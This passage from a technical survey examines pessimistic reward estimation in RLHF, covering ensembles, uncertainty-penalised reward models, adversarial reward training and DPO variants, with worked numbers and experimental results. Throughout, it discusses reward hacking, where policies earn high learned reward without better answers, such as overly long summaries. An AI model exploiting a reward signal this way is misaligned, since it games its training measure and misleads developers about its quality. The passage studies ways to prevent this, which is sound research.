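With the floor, the penalty on $a_4$ never falls below 0.41, so the learner always picks $a_3$, even if no one attacks. A floor below 0.097 would let the learner find $a_4$ in clean data, but the set would then contain the true weights only if the attacker controlled less than about 0.5% of the votes.

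The theoretical floors can be much more conservative. With 1% corruption, one step and ten features, Mandal and colleagues' permanent slack is 0.19 per comparison. Even if every comparison were between the same two responses and raters preferred one 73% of the time, the set would still include rewards that score the two equally.

The learner also has to choose the floor without being able to measure the error it guards against. Mandal and colleagues take the corruption level as an input, but a clean dataset and a corrupted one can look alike. If the assumed level is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the learner gives up reward unnecessarily.

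When raters disagree, a floor only keeps the learner at its starting point. A floor of 0.57 would keep the true mean difference between $x$ and $y$ in the set, but the learner would then stay with whichever of the two was the reference. If the reference were $y$, it would lose 0.5.

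## Pessimism with neural reward models, and what experiments show

A pessimistic learner has to find the lowest reward that is plausible for each policy given the comparisons. When rewards are linear in known features, a short formula gives this value. Developers of language models usually train an entire neural network to predict rewards, and nobody has a practical way to compute the lowest plausible reward for such a network. Developers instead use substitutes that lower the scores of unfamiliar responses. Most experiments on these substitutes keep the dataset fixed and look for reward hacking, in which a policy earns high learned rewards without giving better answers. Only a few vary the amount of data, which is necessary to test whether the gap between the pessimistic and oracle policies vanishes as data grows.

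### Why exact confidence sets are out of reach

The linear method needs a matrix with one row and one column for each feature. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* takes 3,072 features from Gemma-7b-it, a Google language model, so its matrix has about 9.4 million entries. For a network with 7 billion trainable weights, the corresponding matrix would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. Training that network would also change its features, so the developer couldn't compute the matrix just once. The paper's theory applies most directly to a linear layer on top of frozen features.

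FREEHAND's confidence set doesn't need such a matrix because it contains every reward function that fits the votes nearly as well as the best one. But a large network can fit the votes equally well while giving almost any score to a response unlike those in the data. If the set includes all of these functions, nearly every new response has the same worst-case reward, and the learner can do little more than copy the dataset. A smaller set requires an assumption about how rewards generalise from one text to another. The learner would also have to search the set again each time the policy changed, without a closed-form solution.

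### Subtracting an uncertainty estimate

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained policies against a learned reward and scored the results with a stronger reward model that stood in for human judgment. The two scores diverged as training continued. Coste and colleagues, and then Eisenstein and colleagues, responded by training several reward models and combining their scores. Let $R_1,\dots,R_K$ be the scores of one response, with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$. The main rules are

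$$\text{mean: } \mu, \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_i R_i, \qquad \text{variance penalty: } \mu - \lambda s^2 .$$

Both groups found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, and Eisenstein and colleagues warned that the members can share the same mistakes.

Agreement between models can be a poor sign of certainty. In the four-action example with a large dataset and one misleading vote, five models trained on the same data from different random starting points all reach the same maximum of the likelihood and give $a_1$ a reward of 1.46. Because they agree perfectly, every rule above picks $a_1$, as the greedy policy does.

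Suppose each of the five models instead trains on a random resample of the comparisons. About 37% of resamples omit the decisive vote, so there is a 90% chance that at least one model trains without it. If that model returns the shortest best-fitting weight vector, it gives $a_1$ a reward of about 0.05 and $a_4$ a reward of 0.1, so the worst-case rule picks $a_4$.

The models also need a common baseline, because comparisons don't fix the level of each model's scores. Suppose one model puts A 1 unit above B, another puts B 3 units above A, and the first model's scores all happen to be shifted down by 10 units. The worst-case rule then uses only the first model's scores and picks A. If each model's scores are instead measured relative to its score for B, the worst-case scores are −3 for A and 0 for B, so the rule picks B.

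A single network can also estimate its own uncertainty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train a network (PURM) that outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. The predicted chance that raters prefer response 1 to response 0 is

$$\int \sigma(z)\,\mathcal{N}\big(z;\ \mu_1-\mu_0,\ s_1^2+s_0^2\big)\,dz ,$$

where $\mathcal N(z;m,v)$ is the normal density with mean $m$ and variance $v$. Votes on one pair can't separate the mean from the spread. A difference of 1 with no spread predicts 73% of votes for the better response, and so does a difference of 2 with a standard deviation of about 2.8. The network has to separate them using patterns across many pairs.

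PURM's effective reward is $\mu - \lambda u$, where $u$ is the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses. This penalty differs from the one used in a lower confidence bound.

- **It includes disagreement among raters.** When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, the estimated uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell. Disagreement doesn't disappear as comparisons accumulate, so the penalty may not either.
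- **It can be small for an overrated response.** If all standard deviations are 1, two responses with equal means overlap completely, while two whose means differ by 4 have an overlap of 0.14. With the paper's $\lambda$ of 10, a response that scores 4 units above all the others would have a penalty of 1.4, and a typical response could have one near 10.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* measures how unusual a response is. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a vector $h$ that should keep only the information relevant to preferences. The effective reward is

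$$r - \gamma_{\text{pen}}\sqrt{(h-m)^\top S^{-1}(h-m)},$$

where $m$ and $S$ are the mean and covariance of these vectors for responses from the model before reinforcement learning. The square root is a Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger when it lies in a direction in which ordinary responses vary little.

This formula resembles the width in pessimistic MLE, with $m$ as the reference vector. But $S$ describes the spread of responses, while the matrix in the width describes the differences between the responses that raters compared. If $\gamma_{\text{pen}}$ stayed fixed, many more votes on the same kinds of responses would shrink the radius $R_n$ but leave this penalty almost unchanged.

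*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-N sampling. It builds on random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict another's outputs on familiar inputs, so a large prediction error indicates an unfamiliar response. The paper proves an improvement over ordinary best-of-N in linear and two-layer settings, which it describes as simplified models meant to build intuition.

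### One formula behind the ensemble rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of these rules from one problem. Let $p$ be the learner's distribution over the possible rewards of a response. An adversary may replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$ but pays for the change:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

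The result $\tilde r$ replaces the learned reward in the usual objective with a KL penalty. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, then $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}] = e^{-\mu/\beta + s^2/(2\beta^2)}$, so

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

This is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. As $\beta$ grows, the adversary is penalized more for changing the distribution, and the formula approaches the mean. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the general formula approaches the lowest reward possible under $p$, which for an ensemble is the lowest score.

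Suppose four of five models give a response a score of 3 and the fifth gives it 0. The mean is 2.4 and the sample variance, with a divisor of four, is 1.8.

| $\beta$ | General formula | Mean minus variance$/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.32 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −6.60 |

With a weak KL penalty, the normal approximation falls far below the lowest score. It also depends on a variance that is hard to estimate from a few models, with a relative error of about 71% for an ensemble of five, according to Hahami and colleagues. They still recommend the normal formula as the default for small ensembles because the general formula is sensitive to a single low score.

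They also present a Bayesian derivation, but it reverses the sign and gives $\mu + s^2/(2\beta)$. It treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response is optimal, which favours responses that might score very high. A learner that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty would use $\mu$ alone, so the pessimistic sign comes from the adversary and not from Bayesian reasoning.

A variance penalty also shrinks faster than the penalty in pessimistic MLE, which is proportional to the standard deviation. With $\beta = 0.1$, the variance penalty is 5 when the standard deviation is 1, but only 0.0005 when the standard deviation is 0.01. If the standard deviation shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ and $\beta$ stays fixed, the variance penalty shrinks as $1/n$ and eventually falls below the typical error. This does little harm if the KL penalty is part of the goal, because the loss from a small error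 is then also proportional to the square of the error. If $\beta$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, as it may when the goal is true reward alone, the variance penalty and the typical error shrink at the same rate.

The paper contains no experiments, and its derivation assumes that $p$ already describes the uncertainty well. The paper also uses the same $\beta$ for the adversary and the KL penalty, and calls this a simplification.

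### Training the reward model against the policy

Another substitute lets the reward model change while the policy learns. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, call their version for Bradley-Terry rewards PRPO. Apart from an optional change to the opponent, its objective is

$$\max_\pi\min_r\; P_r(\pi \text{ beats } \bar\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\,D(\hat r, r).$$

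Here $\bar\pi$ is a moving average of earlier policies, and $D(\hat r, r)$ measures how far the votes predicted by $r$ differ from those predicted by the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat r$ on pairs like those in the data. (The paper prints a minus sign before $\lambda$, but that would favor reward models far from $\hat r$.) Each round updates the policy slightly to raise the objective and the reward model slightly to lower it. The penalty on $D$ replaces the boundary of a confidence set. Lowering the reward of a common response increases the penalty substantially because it changes many predicted votes, while lowering the reward of a response that the data never tests barely increases it.

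$D$ is an average over pairs, so the adversary loses its influence only if the weight $\lambda$ on $D$ grows with the dataset. With a fixed $\lambda$, the learner remains pessimistic even with unlimited data. The practical algorithm also replaces part of the original objective with an upper bound, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that maximising the resulting objective is not equivalent to maximising the original.

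Their other algorithm, P3O, replaces the reward with a general preference function, which changes what pessimism does. Suppose raters always prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ and never see $y_3$. With rewards, a pessimistic learner avoids $y_3$. With preferences, the learner plays a game against an opponent who may choose $y_3$, and it must assume that $y_3$ could beat $y_1$ or lose to it. It gets its best guarantee by choosing $y_1$ and $y_3$ half the time each, so pessimism makes it use a response it has no evidence about. Gupta and colleagues prevent this by limiting the opponent to responses that the data covers. The learned policy then does nearly as well as any covered policy, even if the data doesn't cover every possible opponent.

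*Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* also trains the policy against an adversarial reward, and reports better results in human-assisted evaluation on dialogue and summarisation. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model pessimistic before the final policy is trained. Without a KL penalty, policies trained on that reward could move far from the reference policy and still give good answers, while policies trained on the ordinary reward were vulnerable to reward hacking.

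### Adding a supervised term

Some methods avoid a game by building pessimism into DPO's loss. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, include one of them, value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), in their tutorial. Its offline version looks for a reward that fits the votes but does not promise much:

$$\min_r\Big\{-\tfrac1n L_n(r) + \alpha\,\max_\pi J_\beta(\pi; r)\Big\},$$

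where $J_\beta(\pi;r)$ is the penalised objective under reward $r$. A baseline policy $\pi_b$ fixes the level of the rewards, so that $\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}[r(s,a)] = 0$ on each prompt.

Let $\pi_r$ be the best penalised policy under $r$. As before, $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z_r$, and the highest value of the penalised objective is the average of $\beta\log Z_r$. Averaging the equation for $r$ over the baseline's responses makes the left side zero, so

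$$\max_\pi J_\beta(\pi;r) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho,\;a\sim\pi_b}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right].$$

The learner can therefore optimise the policy directly by minimising

$$\text{DPO loss} \;-\; \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho,\;a\sim\pi_b}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The added term rewards the policy for giving the baseline's responses a high probability, as supervised fine-tuning does with example answers. Regularized preference optimization (RPO) starts from a max-min problem and reaches a loss of the same form, which doesn't require the learner to store a confidence set. Its baseline is usually the preferred answers in the dataset.

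The term corrects a weakness of DPO, whose loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in a comparison. The policies in this table have the same DPO loss, because each gives the preferred answer 100 times as often as the rejected one.

| Policy | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Unseen answers | $-\log$ probability of preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 0.9% | 9.1% | 0.11 |
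| Q | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 2.30 |

Policy Q mostly gives answers that nobody has judged. With the preferred answer as the baseline, the supervised term favours P.

The weight $\alpha$ must shrink as data accumulates if the policy is to approach the oracle. Suppose two responses differ in reward by 0.1, the reference gives each half the time, and the baseline always gives the worse one. Raters choose the better response 52.5% of the time. With unlimited data and $\alpha = 0.05$, the fitted difference $d$ satisfies

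$$\sigma(d) + 0.05\,\pi_r(\text{better response}) = 0.525,$$

which gives $d \approx 0$. The policy then keeps giving the better response only half the time. A weight proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ would remove this error at the usual rate.

Ahmed, Wang and Wang propose a robust form of DPO for sparse and uneven comparisons. It optimises the worst-case reward in a set that depends on the data, and they show that fine-tuning an ordinary DPO model can produce the robust policy. χPO also changes DPO's loss, but its extra term penalises large density ratios and needs no baseline responses.

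### Simulations with a known true reward

A direct test of convergence requires a known true reward and datasets of increasing size. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses this setup to compare greedy and pessimistic policies in a variation on the earlier four-action simulation, with true weights $(-1,\ 0.1,\ 1)$.

| Action | Features | True reward | Share of draws |
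|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (0.2, 0, 0.1) | −0.10 | 45% |
| $a_2$ | (0.1, −0.9, 0.1) | −0.09 | 45% |
| $a_3$ | (0.2, 0.1, −0.1) | −0.29 | 10% |
| $a_4$ | (0, 0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 0% |

Over 100 runs, the estimation error fell as the dataset grew but the greedy policy's gap stayed flat.

However, this design is a weak test of the pessimistic policy. If raters only compare $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ with one another, their votes do not determine how $a_4$ compares with the other three. These comparisons do not test one combination of the weights, which affects the rewards of the first three actions about 17 times as much as that of $a_4$. The paper's penalty measures uncertainty relative to a reference vector of zero, so with a little regularisation it is much smaller for $a_4$ than for the others. A pessimistic learner would tend to pick $a_4$ for that reason alone. It would still tend to do so if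 the true weights were about $(0.98,\ -0.12,\ 0.89)$, which produce the same votes but make $a_4$ the worst action.

The description of the data could also mean that raters judge each drawn action against a baseline of zero. The votes would then determine all three weights, and the greedy policy would usually find $a_4$ after several thousand votes. The original simulation by Zhu and colleagues is the better demonstration because its data covers the best action.

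A separate simulation in *Dual Active Learning* tests the predicted $1/\sqrt n$ rate. The algorithm selects comparisons from 10,000 candidates and assigns them to 20 simulated raters of differing reliability. After about 700 comparisons, the gap between the pessimistic and oracle policies closely follows a $1/\sqrt n$ curve. This supports the predicted rate but doesn't show that pessimism was necessary, because every candidate comparison includes the best action, which gives good coverage, and the plot doesn't include a greedy policy.

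The paper also tests its method for choosing comparisons on PRISM. With a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons, a greedy rule, which picks the answer with the highest predicted reward, chose answers with an average human score of 69.7 when the method selected the comparisons and 68.7 when they were random. The greedy rule uses no pessimism, so the improvement comes from better data.

### Control tasks

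Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, limit the actions that a policy may take. Their method, PRC, first trains a policy $\pi_0$ to imitate the dataset. The final policy may add a correction of at most $b$ in each dimension:

$$\pi(s) = \pi_0(s) + c(s), \qquad c(s)\in[-b,b]^m ,$$

clipped to the allowed actions, where $m$ is the number of action dimensions. The learner then maximises the fitted reward within this box. The box rules out unfamiliar actions and makes the optimisation easier.

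They tested PRC on simulated robots from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, with votes generated from the known rewards. They report that it always found a policy better than the one that produced the data. This is evidence of safe improvement, a weaker result than convergence to the oracle. For example, if the imitation policy moves a joint by 0.2, the best movement is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.1, the final policy cannot reach the best action, however many comparisons there are.

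Kang and Oh's APPO, which also trains a policy against an adversarial reward model, performed about as well as the best existing methods on simulated control tasks. These results don't show how APPO's gap to the oracle changes with the dataset.

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) varies the amount of feedback. Its learner has a large fixed record of actions and their results but must choose which states receive reward labels. It fits a pessimistic reward model to the labels and then applies an offline learning algorithm. The labels are numerical rewards, not preferences, so the study tests the limit claim only by analogy.

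Their bound on the gap has the form

$$\Gamma_{\text{data}} + \frac{2\alpha_k}{1-\gamma_{\text{disc}}}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi^\star}\big[w_k(s,a)^2\big]},$$

where $w_k$ is the uncertainty about the reward after $k$ labels, $\alpha_k$ scales the penalty and $\gamma_{\text{disc}}$ discounts later rewards. The expectation is over the states and actions that the optimal policy visits. More labels can shrink the term on the right but not $\Gamma_{\text{data}}$, which depends on the fixed record of actions.

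The SURE selection rule gives labelling priority to states whose rewards are uncertain and which lie on paths towards states that currently look valuable. The table shows the share of states that needed labels before the learned policy reached 95% of the return achieved with every reward labelled, averaged over 50 trials.

| Task | SURE | Most uncertain states | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 2.25% |
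| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
| Simulated running robot (HalfCheetah) | 0.71% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

In the mazes, labelling the most uncertain states was little better than labelling random ones. This fits the theory, in which only uncertainty about what the oracle policy would do adds to the bound. But every selection rule in the table used a pessimistic reward model, so the experiment does not compare pessimism with a greedy alternative. The fully labelled policy also comes from the same limited record of actions, and the oracle policy may be better than it.

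### Language models

For language models, nobody knows the true reward or the oracle policy, so experimenters usually use another model to judge which answers are better. A higher win rate shows that a policy has improved by that judge's standards, but it doesn't measure the remaining gap to the oracle policy.

Gupta and colleagues first varied coverage in a small problem with three responses. They raised the probability of sampling one response from 0 to 0.2 and searched for the best policy under each objective. When raters disliked the rarely sampled response, the pessimistic objective with a restricted opponent did well, especially when that response was almost absent from the data. When raters liked it, methods without pessimism could do better with only a little evidence. They scored each policy by its worst result against any covered response, so the experiment tested competition with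 covered policies, not convergence to the oracle.

Their language-model experiments kept the preference data fixed. For summarisation, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy against preference and reward models with 3 billion parameters. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the summaries. At each method's best point in training, P3O's summaries won 65% of comparisons with DPO's and 63% with REINFORCE's. REINFORCE is a standard reinforcement learning method without pessimism. DPO became much worse with long training, while P3O and PRPO did not.

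REINFORCE learned to write overly long summaries even though it had a lower KL divergence from the reference than the pessimistic methods. KL divergence was therefore a poor indicator of reward hacking here.

The results for a helpful assistant with 8 billion parameters were less clear. Nash-EMA, which uses a preference model without pessimism, won 67% of comparisons with P3O, but its answers were also 40–50% longer. P3O and PRPO did much better against it when conciseness was also a judging criterion, so the ranking depended on how answers were judged.

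Sun and colleagues trained PURM and several alternatives from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four preference datasets. They then used each reward model to train Qwen2.5-3B, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the trained models' answers with those of GPT-4o.

| Reward model | Highest win rate | Training steps before the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensemble of five, mean | 47.0% | 896 |
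| Ensemble of five, worst case | 50.3% | 896 |
| Ensemble of five, variance penalty | 47.8% | 896 |
| PURM | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensembles delayed the decline, but only the worst-case rule raised the peak win rate, and only slightly. PURM delayed the decline longer and reached a higher peak. Its performance eventually declined too, so the penalty postponed reward hacking but did not prevent it. The datasets did not grow during these tests, and training longer against a fixed reward model does not have the same effect as adding comparisons.

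*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* tested InfoRM with and without its distance penalty on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using fixed datasets and GPT-4 as the judge. On helpfulness prompts with Llama2-7B, InfoRM with the penalty won 59.8% of comparisons against a standard reward model and lost 10.9%. Most of that advantage came from InfoRM itself. Against InfoRM alone, the version with the penalty won 28.2% and lost 24.2%, and the rest were ties. The penalty helped more on harmlessness prompts, where the same comparison gave 39.2% wins and 16.3% losses. Comparing the penalized version only with a standard reward model would therefore overstate the benefit of pessimism.

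### When the uncertainty estimate misses the error

A penalty helps only if it is large where the reward model is wrong. Suppose an answer has a true reward of 0.2, but all five members of an ensemble overrate long answers and score this one at about 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the variance penalty is $0.01/0.2 = 0.05$, which leaves an effective reward of 2.45. Adding more members with the same bias would not help.

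Sun and colleagues found a related problem when they tested reward models on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text, all of which differed from the training data. Their five-member ensemble's uncertainty estimates were nearly the same on these topics as on familiar conversations, whereas PURM's estimates were higher on the unfamiliar material.

An estimate may also rank responses correctly by uncertainty but have the wrong scale. If the estimated standard deviation is a third of the correct value, the variance penalty is a ninth of the correct size. Hahami and colleagues therefore regard calibration as essential when $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. They note that the usual training data makes calibration harder because it records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same binary label.

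Developers can instead tune the strength of the pessimism by experiment. In PURM's tests, a weight of zero performed about the same as the standard reward model, 10 worked best, and 50 stopped the policy from learning a stable strategy. A weight tuned on one dataset could be too large for a dataset a hundred times the size, because a valid confidence radius would be about a tenth as wide.
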